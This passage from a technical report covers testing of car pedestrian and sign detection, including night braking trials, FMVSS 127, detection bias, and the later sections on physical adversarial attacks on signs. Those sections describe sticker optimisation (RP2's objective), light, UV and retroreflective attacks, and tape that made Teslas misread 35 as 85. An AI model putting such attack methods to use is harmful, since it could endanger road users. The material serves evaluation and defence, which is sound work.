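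Testers can check a grid by running the detector on a separate set of ordinary recordings and assigning each miss to a cell. Misses that fit no cell suggest that the grid lacks a value. If a cell contains both easy passes and repeated failures, an unlisted factor probably separates them, and the tester should identify it and add it to the grid.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied lighting and clothing in track tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They drove three 2023-model cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the road at night. The crossing was unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends. They also changed the dummy's clothes,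 from black to clothing with reflective strips.

Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in every run but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. Extra light from the car's headlamps improved braking, but extra street lighting had inconsistent effects.

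The Forester succeeded in almost every run, so a car on sale at the time could handle these scenes. The results do not show which part failed in the other two cars. The strips may have confused the network that processes the camera image, or the camera may have captured too poor an image for any network to use. Kidd and Spivey leave both explanations open. Three models are too few to show how common the problem is.

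AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similar tests by AAA, the American motoring association. Pedestrian braking systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in AAA's 2019 tests and 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing varied between cars, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Carey notes in *AAA* that the clothing was an ANSI Class 3 outfit of the type that roadside assistance crews wear. An average over several cars might show no effect, so a manufacturer has to test its own system.

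When IIHS introduced a night test of pedestrian autobrake in 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). Crash data are consistent with these track results. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that such systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, so the reduction comes mostly from crashes in better light.

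### The US rule for pedestrian braking

The US regulation Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 sets legal tests for some of these scenes. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a new light vehicle to warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching an adult or child pedestrian mannequin. The system has to operate at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, a car at 73 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, so on an unlit road its headlamps have to make a person recognisable at that distance.

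Testers run the daylight tests at 2,000 lux or more and the dark tests at 0.2 lux or less, with low beams and again with high beams. The crossings lit to 10 and 20 lux in the IIHS study fall between these two ranges, as do most street-lit roads. The tests exclude rain, fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun. The track is dry and has good grip, and the sensors are clean. The rule covers two of the 16 combinations of light and weather in the example grid: clear daylight and a clear unlit night. The test conditions do not mention reflective clothing.

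A separate clause on dirt requires a car to detect when a blocked sensor degrades its performance and to show the driver a warning light. This protects people only if someone is there to take over. Another test limits needless braking, using a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches.

NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and amended it that November to correct an error in the test with a pedestrian hidden from view (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. In April 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) still described carmakers as "in limbo" over whether the rule would take effect and in what form.

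On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as done, but the proposal was still open for public comment. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency doubted that all manufacturers could comply in time, and those that did not could not legally sell the affected cars. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

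NHTSA (2025) also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer rating programme by one model year, from 2026 to 2027. In the meantime, a buyer or assessor cannot assume that a new car with pedestrian braking has passed the tests in darkness.

### Children and skin tone

The mannequins represent very few kinds of people. To cover a wider variety, researchers label the people in street images by group. Li, Chen and colleagues did this for 8,311 images in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first posted in 2023, and ran eight pedestrian detectors on them. The proportion of children the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults they missed.

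Part of the gap may come from size. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and the JAAD-trained detector missed small figures most often. To separate size from other causes, a tester can compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. A developer might need a sharper camera if size is the cause, or more pictures of children if it is not. The risk to a child at 30 metres is the same whatever the cause, so the safety requirement should use the gap measured at equal distance.

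The evidence on skin tone is more limited. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern labelled pedestrians in a large American driving dataset as lighter- or darker-skinned for their 2019 study *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. Standard detectors found lighter-skinned pedestrians more accurately, and neither time of day nor partial concealment explained the difference. Skin tone is hard for human labellers to judge from small figures in street photographs, so many pedestrians have no usable label. Li and colleagues obtained 20,115 labels for age but only 3,513 for skin tone.

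Both studies tested research detectors on single images, so they cannot establish how much detection differs between these groups in any production car. They do give testers good reason to report miss rates by group. Each group needs a large enough sample, since a test set with 40 children and no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate for children is below about 7%.

Wheelchair users, people on crutches, and workers kneeling by a manhole are even rarer, and random recordings may contain only a handful of each. A team can stage these encounters at low speed with actors or dummies, then count them separately from the random sample so they do not distort the overall miss rate.

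### Fog, snow and dirt

Testers can add simulated weather to existing images instead of waiting for bad weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. It applies 15 types of corruption to ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, several kinds of blur, and camera noise. The performance of standard detectors fell to between 30 and 60% of its level on clean images.

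Such a benchmark allows a fair comparison between detectors because each one receives the same scenes with the same damage. It is much weaker evidence of how they perform in fog, because its fog is a cloudy pattern over the whole picture and does not thicken with distance as real fog does. A pedestrian at 40 metres therefore stays about as visible as one at 10, although the distant one matters more for braking. The 15 types of damage also leave out rain and dirt on the lens.

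Real images avoid this problem. ACDC, a dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021, has 4,006 images, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each is paired with a photograph of the same place in clear conditions, which helps to separate the effect of the weather from that of the street. However, the people and cars differ between the two photographs, and a thousand images per condition contain far too few independent pedestrians to support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000.

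A patch of mud on the windscreen stays in the same part of the image until someone cleans it, whereas a raindrop may run off within a second. A person approaching from the muddy side therefore stays hidden frame after frame. To reproduce this, testers should apply the same patch to a whole video. Randomising the dirt in each frame makes the misses look more independent than they are, which overstates the detector's performance when a tracker combines the frames.

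### Flashing emergency lights

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, identified emergency-vehicle lights as a factor that few testers would have included in a grid of test conditions. They wanted to know why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, so they filmed a car with police-style lights on its roof. They used cameras from a Tesla Model 3, a second car whose maker they do not name, and five add-on driver-assistance devices, and ran the videos through four openly available object detectors.

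In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame without the lights and at 0.03 in a frame with them. For one set of lights, both the brightness and the confidence score rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres in each cycle.

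The colour and pattern of the lights also affected detection scores. The Faster R-CNN detector scored above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights, but with red and blue lights a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4. Scores fluctuated more in the dark, and three tracking programs did not eliminate the fluctuations.

PaniCar tested the detection of cars, so its numbers do not apply to pedestrians. Feldman and colleagues used four detectors trained on general photographs, not the carmakers' own, and they warn that their findings may not explain the Tesla crashes. NHTSA told them that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. This makes the effect plausible in production cars but does not confirm it as the cause.

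The obvious next test is a person beside a vehicle with flashing lights. Police officers and breakdown crews stand there at night in reflective clothing, which combines the conditions of PaniCar with those of the IIHS study. Neither study tested that combination, but a test grid that varies lights and clothing separately would include it.

### Signs that are faded, foreign or meant for someone else

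With unusual signs, a car can detect and identify the sign correctly and still respond wrongly, a problem that is less common with pedestrians. Many trucks in Europe, for example, carry round stickers showing the truck's own speed limit, and a car may read "80" on one and treat it as its own limit. It can make similar mistakes with a stop sign printed on a billboard or a speed limit that applies only to the exit lane.

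A test of these cases must label each sign with both its type and whether it applies to the car. Common benchmarks label only the type. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, for example, consists of pictures cropped around a single sign, which leaves out the truck or billboard that would show the sign doesn't apply. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark and still treat every sticker of a sign as a real one.

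People who label test images usually leave out faded or partly hidden signs that they cannot read, so the test set contains only legible signs. They could instead record the true sign from a map or an earlier visit. A branch that hides one digit is more dangerous than one that hides the whole sign, since "120" becomes a clear "20". The tester should count such misreadings separately from missed signs, because they may make the car brake hard on a fast road.

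Traffic signs can differ between countries in ways a driver hardly notices. Speed-limit signs have a white background in Germany and a yellow one in Sweden. If the ODD is "European roads", the test should include both, and the number of examples from each country should reflect that ODD, not how easy they are to collect.

Roadworks combine several of these problems. A temporary speed limit sign may stand beside a permanent one that nobody has covered, and the correct reading is whichever sign takes precedence. Because production cars store the signs they detect, a test on single images cannot show whether a car drops the temporary limit when the roadworks end. The tester has to drive the whole route or replay it to check this.

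### Photographs, tracks, simulations and generated scenes

No single method can provide all these tests. Simulation here means a computer model that draws the scene and calculates how the car moves in it. Generated scenes are images or videos that a generative network creates or alters, for example by turning a daytime recording into a snowy night.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
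|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | How often the detector misses real people and signs in the recorded conditions | What the car would have done, and scenes that nobody recorded |
| Track tests | Whether a whole car brakes in a staged scene | Whether it reacts to people as it does to dummies, and any rate that needs thousands of runs |
| Simulation | The effect of changing one factor at a time, including in collisions | Whether the detector responds to drawn images as it does to camera images |
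| Generated scenes | Possible weaknesses in scenes too rare or dangerous to film | How often the failure would occur, and whether the label is still correct |

Generated scenes need the most caution. When a network adds snow to a street image, it may blur a distant pedestrian into the background, so the original label marks a person no one could find. It may also draw people who look more typical than real ones, which makes the test too easy. Testers need to inspect at least a sample of the images before attributing a miss to the detector.

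Testers can also combine methods, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did when they fed detection rates from a real road into a simulated car. This approach does not depend on the realism of computer-generated images, but it covers only the conditions the team filmed.

### Checking a simulated failure on the road

A simulated scene that looks convincing to a person can still affect a network differently from a camera image, because networks are sensitive to faint patterns. It is therefore more useful to compare the detector's outputs. A tester can film a dummy on a track, rebuild the same approach in the simulator with the same light, clothing and speed, and run the same network on both. If the detector first finds the real dummy at 38 metres and the simulated one at 52, the simulation overstates the time a car at 50 km/h has to react by about one second.

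A simulator that matches real tests in a few ordinary daylight scenes may still be inaccurate in rain. The tester should repeat the comparison in the conditions where the safety claim relies on simulation, and then stage some of the simulated failures on the track. Any failure that also occurs on the track is real. Before dismissing one that does not, the tester should check that the staged scene matched the simulated one, because a small difference in headlamp angle or dummy position may explain the different result.

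Teams tend to stage only the simulated failures, since those are the interesting cases, but they also need to stage some of the simulated passes to estimate how many real failures the simulator misses. Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 scenes and reports 500 failures. The team stages 20 of the failures on a track, and 14 occur there too, which suggests that about 350 of the 500 are real. It also stages 20 of the 9,500 passes, and the car hits the dummy in one, which suggests that the simulator missed about 475 real failures. On these figures, it found fewer than half of the real failures.

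With only 20 staged passes, the estimate of 475 is very rough, and the true number could be a small fraction of it or several times as large. Even if all 20 staged passes had avoided a collision, they would show only that fewer than about 14% of simulated passes are wrong, which could still mean more than 1,000 undetected failures. A claim that relies on simulated passes needs hundreds of staged passes to support it, spread over the conditions where the simulator's results are least certain.

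## Defining the attacker and testing signs in the laboratory

Unlike results from tests in fog or darkness, attack test results depend on what the tester allows the attacker to do. A claim that stickers caused a network to err in 85% of frames means little unless the tester states those limits.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An attacker may want to hide a sign, create one that does not exist, or change how a network reads one. An attack of the third kind is targeted if only one chosen wrong label counts as success, and untargeted if any wrong label counts. Success rates can differ greatly between the two. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign and tested two networks that classify signs. When the team cropped the photographs partly at random, one network gave the chosen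 label in 60% of cases and a wrong label in all of them.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target network. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate network that anyone can inspect and tries it on the target. Wang, Xie and colleagues consider transfer the realistic threat to cars on sale because manufacturers keep their software closed. Eykholt and colleagues chose the white-box setting because an attacker might reconstruct the network and because developers of defences need to know what a strong attacker could do. A manufacturer can always run the white-box test on its own network, but an outside assessor often cannot.

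Attackers also differ in their access to the sign. One might replace its whole face with a printed poster, add stickers to part of it, or only shine light on it from the roadside. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* also describes placing a sticker on the camera, which requires access to the car but not to the sign.

A sticker affects every car that passes until someone removes it, whereas projected light disappears when the attacker leaves. The effect must also last long enough within a single approach. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames at ten frames a second. If the car stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign has to work in all 36 frames.

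The hardest limit to state precisely is how noticeable an attack may be to people. Many attacks on digital images change the pixels too little for anyone to notice. A camera several metres away cannot record such small changes, so physical attacks use larger ones. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fool the detector Faster R-CNN. According to the paper, people would probably notice the alterations but would still read the signs correctly.

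*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why an attacker would go to this trouble when anyone can put a bag over a stop sign, knock it over or cover it with a picture of another sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a driverless car has to cope with missing ones anyway. These are strong reasons not to treat the stickers as a wholly new danger. With stickers, though, people still see the correct sign and have no reason to report it, so the attack could continue for months. A test of an elaborate pattern should therefore check whether people notice it, since a conspicuous pattern has little advantage over a bag.

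### Searching for a pattern that works throughout the approach

Most printed attacks rely on the same kind of search. Software starts with a pattern inside a fixed area of the sign, simulates how it would look under many conditions, and measures how close the network comes to the wrong answer. It then adjusts the colours slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats this many times. Eykholt and colleagues call their version RP2, for Robust Physical Perturbations. It looks for the pattern δ that minimises

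λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + mean over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The terms are as follows:

- δ is the change in colour at each pixel. M is the mask, a grid with ones where the attacker may alter the sign and zeros everywhere else, so M·δ keeps the changes inside the permitted area.
- ‖M·δ‖ measures the total size of the change. A larger weight λ gives a less conspicuous pattern, usually at some cost in effectiveness.
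- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that matches one of them scores zero.
- xᵢ is one of many images of the sign. The team photographed real signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and added artificial changes such as extra brightness.
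- Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to fit the sign in image *i*.
- f is the network, and y* is the label that the attacker wants. J is the loss, a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to y*.

Because the search averages over many images, a pattern that works at only one distance scores poorly. But the search can still select a pattern that works almost always from far away and rarely from close up, because success at one distance offsets failure at another.

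Hiding a sign from a detector requires a different loss from attacking a classifier, where only one answer has to change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLOv2, which predicts 1,805 boxes per image. Their attack minimizes the highest stop-sign probability in any box, because the detector finds the sign if even one box exceeds the confidence threshold.

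### The dispute over moving cars

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement would defeat attacks on signs. The camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles. If a pattern fools the detector from only a few of them, a car that takes a majority vote over its frames will still detect the sign.

To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs to fool a YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the signs altered with the most effective of their three methods, compared with 65% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The only error they describe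 is that the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames.

The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs there, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. Distance also did not always weaken an attack. The team had altered one set of signs with coarser patterns to fool a separate classifier. The detector found 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered signs. More importantly, Lu and colleagues computed each pattern for a single image and did not average over different views, so they left open whether a search over many views would succeed.

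Eykholt and colleagues ran such a search in their 2017 study. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed the signs with a phone in a moving car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. One of their networks was trained on 17 types of US sign, and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. An attack succeeded if the network classified the stop sign as a speed limit of 45 (US network) or 80 (German network).

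| Alteration | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each success rate from the stationary tests is based on only 15 photographs, so 80% means 12 of 15. The team counted an attack as successful only if the network had correctly read an untouched sign from the same position, which excludes errors that would have happened anyway. The results are good evidence that an attacker can find a pattern that works from many views, but the team had cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the network.

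Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected to this cropping. They ran the published images and videos through two complete detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and reported, without giving detection rates, that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They explained that a classifier only has to label a picture of a sign, while a detector must find the sign in a full scene. Cropping every picture closely and shrinking it to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the changes in size and angle that occur as a car approaches. A detector draws its own boxes less exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. The sign's surroundings also affect the detector's output.

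Eykholt and colleagues had not designed their stickers for these detectors, so the stickers' failure did not show that detectors could resist an attack designed for them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported examples, including physical objects, that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the alterations had to be large.

In a 2018 study, Eykholt and colleagues used a poster to hide a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed it for, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

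Lu and colleagues were therefore right that the attacks of mid-2017 did not fool detectors and that results from cropped signs do not carry over to full scenes. They were wrong to expect the changing view to protect a car, because an attacker can include that change in the search. The 2018 tests reached only 30 feet (about 9 metres), but a car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop. The tests therefore do not show whether the sign would have stayed hidden at the distance where the car must start braking.

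### Shadows, projected light and reflective patches

Later attacks use light instead of printed colours. The simplest casts a shadow across part of the sign. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a shadow attack with its own printed patch on digital images. The two had similar success rates, but the shadow changed the pixels three times as much on average. The larger change may not necessarily look more suspicious, because people often see shadows on signs.

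An attacker can also project a pattern onto a sign. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes software that repairs images of signs altered in this way, and reports that it improved the accuracy of three networks by 54.8% on average. Such a large gain would be unlikely unless the projections had caused many errors, although the figure measures the effect of the repair and not of the attack itself.

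*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack in which fluorescent ink on a sign takes effect when the attacker shines invisible ultraviolet light on it. The attack succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences. An attacker could also use infrared light, which people cannot see but a camera sensor records unless a filter blocks it. A tester who uses a phone with such a filter could miss an effect that the car's camera would record.

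Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so a patch of it on a sign looks bright to a camera close to the headlights. In the preliminary study *WIP* (2024), retroreflective patches reached a 100% success rate in digital simulations but at most 90% in physical experiments. Inspecting or testing the sign in daylight would not show how the patch looks in headlights at night.

Ji and colleagues point out that light attacks can require costly equipment and depend heavily on the surrounding light. A success rate measured in a dark laboratory therefore does not apply to a sunny road.

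### Edge patches

Ji and colleagues developed a printed patch that forms a thin ring along the sign's border and covers less than 10% of the image on average. It leaves the middle of the sign untouched because drivers are likely to notice changes to the digits or symbol. A second network generates the patch's texture, and the search penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign. The attack counts as successful if it causes any wrong label.

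On digital images, the attack's highest success rates during training were between 80% and 92% across four classifiers. For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from the front and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the classifier they had designed it for, and in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% against the other three. All four classifiers read every corresponding unaltered print correctly, so the errors came from the patches.

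These figures come from favourable conditions. The team printed the patterns that had transferred best between classifiers and cropped every photograph before classifying it. If the printed sign fills the width of an A4 page, it looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 76 cm stop sign does at about 5 metres. Even within this short range, success fell as distance increased. The images in the search varied in size by only 10% in either direction, whereas a real sign appears ten times as large at 5 metres as at 50.

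It is also unclear whether people would overlook the patches. Ji and colleagues measured similarity with software and did not ask human observers. Their search penalised average colour differences only above 12, although they describe differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable.

### How laboratory figures can mislead

The success rate is usually the fraction of a video's frames in which the attack works, as in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced several published hiding attacks outdoors and measured them separately at each distance. The table gives their white-box results for RP2 and for FTE, a 2022 attack.

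| Distance to the stop sign | RP2 | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for the whole approach | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row accounts for the car's sign memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to detect and store the sign, then multiply the attack's success rates for all the stretches. They average the result over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. Multiplying the rates assumes that the stretches are independent, which probably makes the estimate too low, since a pattern that works well in one stretch may also work well in the next. But if the car needs only one detected frame to store the sign, RP2 can succeed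 in at most about 10% of approaches, because it hides the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

The estimate suits a car that only shows the sign on the dashboard. For a car that brakes by itself, the 6.6% estimate understates the danger of RP2, because RP2 hides the sign almost completely beyond 20 metres, and a car at 50 km/h that first detects the sign at 15 metres cannot stop in time. FTE has nearly the same estimate but leaves the sign detectable in about half the frames between 20 and 25 metres, so the same car would have a better chance of stopping.

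The table also shows that a result at one distance can mislead. FTE's success rate was 88.9% within 5 metres but 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres.

Transfer rates vary just as much with the choice of networks. The original FTE paper reported a transfer success rate of 89.8%, but when Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the attack on six other detectors, the average was 35.7%. For RP2, the rate was 18.9% in the original paper and 42.6% in their tests. The transfer rate between one surrogate and one target is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for any other network.

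Using several surrogates can help, but testing transfer requires a network that was not used in the optimisation. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch for objects in general on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They tested it on both networks and on a third detector, SSD, so only the SSD result measures transfer. On one of their two datasets, SSD's average precision across all object types was 32.1% with the patch and 52.1% with a plain white one.

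The white patch is a useful control because covering any part of an object can make it harder to detect. The 20-point difference shows the effect of the pattern itself. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison has no row for uncovered objects, so it does not show how much the white patch alone reduced detection.

Without an untouched sign for comparison, testers can also blame an attack for the detector's ordinary misses. Suppose a detector finds an untouched sign from 60 of 100 positions and the altered sign from 30, all among the same 60. The raw miss rate under attack is 70%, but the attack hid the sign from only 50% of the positions where the detector could otherwise find it. Testers should report both figures, since the first measures the danger to the car and the second the effect of the attack. Some of RP2's success beyond 20 metres may also come from ordinary misses, because older YOLO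 detectors are poor at finding small, distant signs.

### A protocol for a laboratory test

1. Before the search begins, write down the attacker's goal, knowledge of the network, permitted area on the sign and equipment, and how long the effect must last. Show the altered sign to people who do not know about the test, and record how many notice something odd.
2. Define success by what the car has to do. For a car that brakes at stop signs, a hiding attack succeeds if the car does not detect the sign before the last point at which it can still stop. An appearing attack succeeds if the false sign lasts long enough for the car to store it.
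3. Test the complete detector on full scenes, with the car's own camera, confidence threshold and tracker. Do not crop images by hand.
4. Use a full-size sign and cover the whole approach, from the greatest distance at which the detector finds an untouched sign until the car has passed it. Repeat the approach at the angles and in the light that the ODD includes, with headlights at night, and report each range of distances separately.
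5. From the same positions, record an untouched sign, a sign with a plain patch of the same size and shape, and the altered sign.
6. Run a white-box search on the target network if it is available. For transfer, use surrogates of several designs and test on networks that played no part in the search.
7. Choose the pattern on one set of recordings and measure it on another, with fresh prints and on different days. Otherwise the result includes the luck of the selection.
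8. Count approaches as well as frames, and publish the raw counts. If a pattern fails in all 30 independent approaches, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds in fewer than about 10% of approaches under those conditions. This limit applies only to that pattern, so the tester should also report how many patterns the team tried and how much computing time the search used.

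## Testing sign attacks on production cars

A tester who rents a production car can see what it displays and does, but not the bounding boxes and confidence scores that its network produces. The tester therefore can't run a white-box search or measure a miss rate per frame, and must instead use transfer attacks and judge them by what appears on the dashboard. Few teams have run such tests, and each early test covered a single make of car.

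### Early tests on single makes

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics supplier, tried to make one car misread speed-limit signs. They do not name the car or its camera. They computed patterns on neural networks they had trained on German signs, using only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear.

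The team expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car, so they screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any. They showed each on a television screen, photographed it from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a different network. About 100 candidates fooled that network in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly. The team chose a smaller set by hand, put the printed signs around a test track and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h, reading the car's output from its internal data network.

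About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap. The patterns had been heavily selected, so this figure is not the chance that a new pattern would work. The team also counted a pattern as successful if the sign system froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car displayed no sign, though a test of hiding attacks would count that as a success.

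In 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first hardware package and a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. Four computer-designed stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers and found that a single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, had the same effect when it extended the middle bar of the 3. One car, whose cruise control could adopt the detected limit, began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

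The car accelerated only after the driver switched on the cruise control by double-tapping its lever. One of the researchers told Fortune (2020) that such an attack was "quite improbable" in the real world before cars become truly autonomous. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

The tape is more like damage to a sign than a computed pattern. A person can think of making a 3 look more like an 8 without using a surrogate network, and dirt could have the same effect by accident. Testers should therefore include such alterations among their unusual scenes even if they consider an attack unlikely. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes another early demonstration that needed no computed pattern, in which a plain red patch on the front camera of a Tesla Model X hid a stop sign. An attacker would need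 access to the car to do this.

### Four cars, two signs and three attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues published a much broader test in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five cars: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the four cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

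The researchers chose RP2, FTE and SIB, the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research networks in physical tests. SIB comes from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which gave 12 altered signs.

None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Under the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published ones, and their SIB did better (84.5% compared with 60.5%). The attacks' later failures are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies.

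The team drove at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They measured the light to make sure it stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, and repeated each test three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. These cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign.

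Only C2 reads both kinds of sign, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and six altered signs for each pair.

| Car | Still remembers a sign after 60 seconds | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | – |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |

Every car displayed the untouched signs in every run. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. FTE had the highest published transfer rate and had reportedly fooled a production car, but it failed against all four cars tested.

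Part of the gap between the two averages would probably appear even if the networks were identical, because the original papers counted individual frames on research detectors, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted cars' whole approaches to a sign.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. The formula for tests without a failure also applies to attacks without a success. With three runs, it allows a true success rate of up to 63%, so an attack that failed all three times could still succeed more often than not under the same conditions. Similarly, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more attempts would probably not have changed the results, because nothing varied between the three runs. This is plausible for the light that afternoon and the speed they tested, but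 not for other light or speeds.

The overall figure has better support than the individual ones. If the 30 combinations were independent, 2 successes would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true share of up to about 20%, still far below 51.6%. The limit should be somewhat higher because the combinations share four cars and three attacks, so they are not independent.

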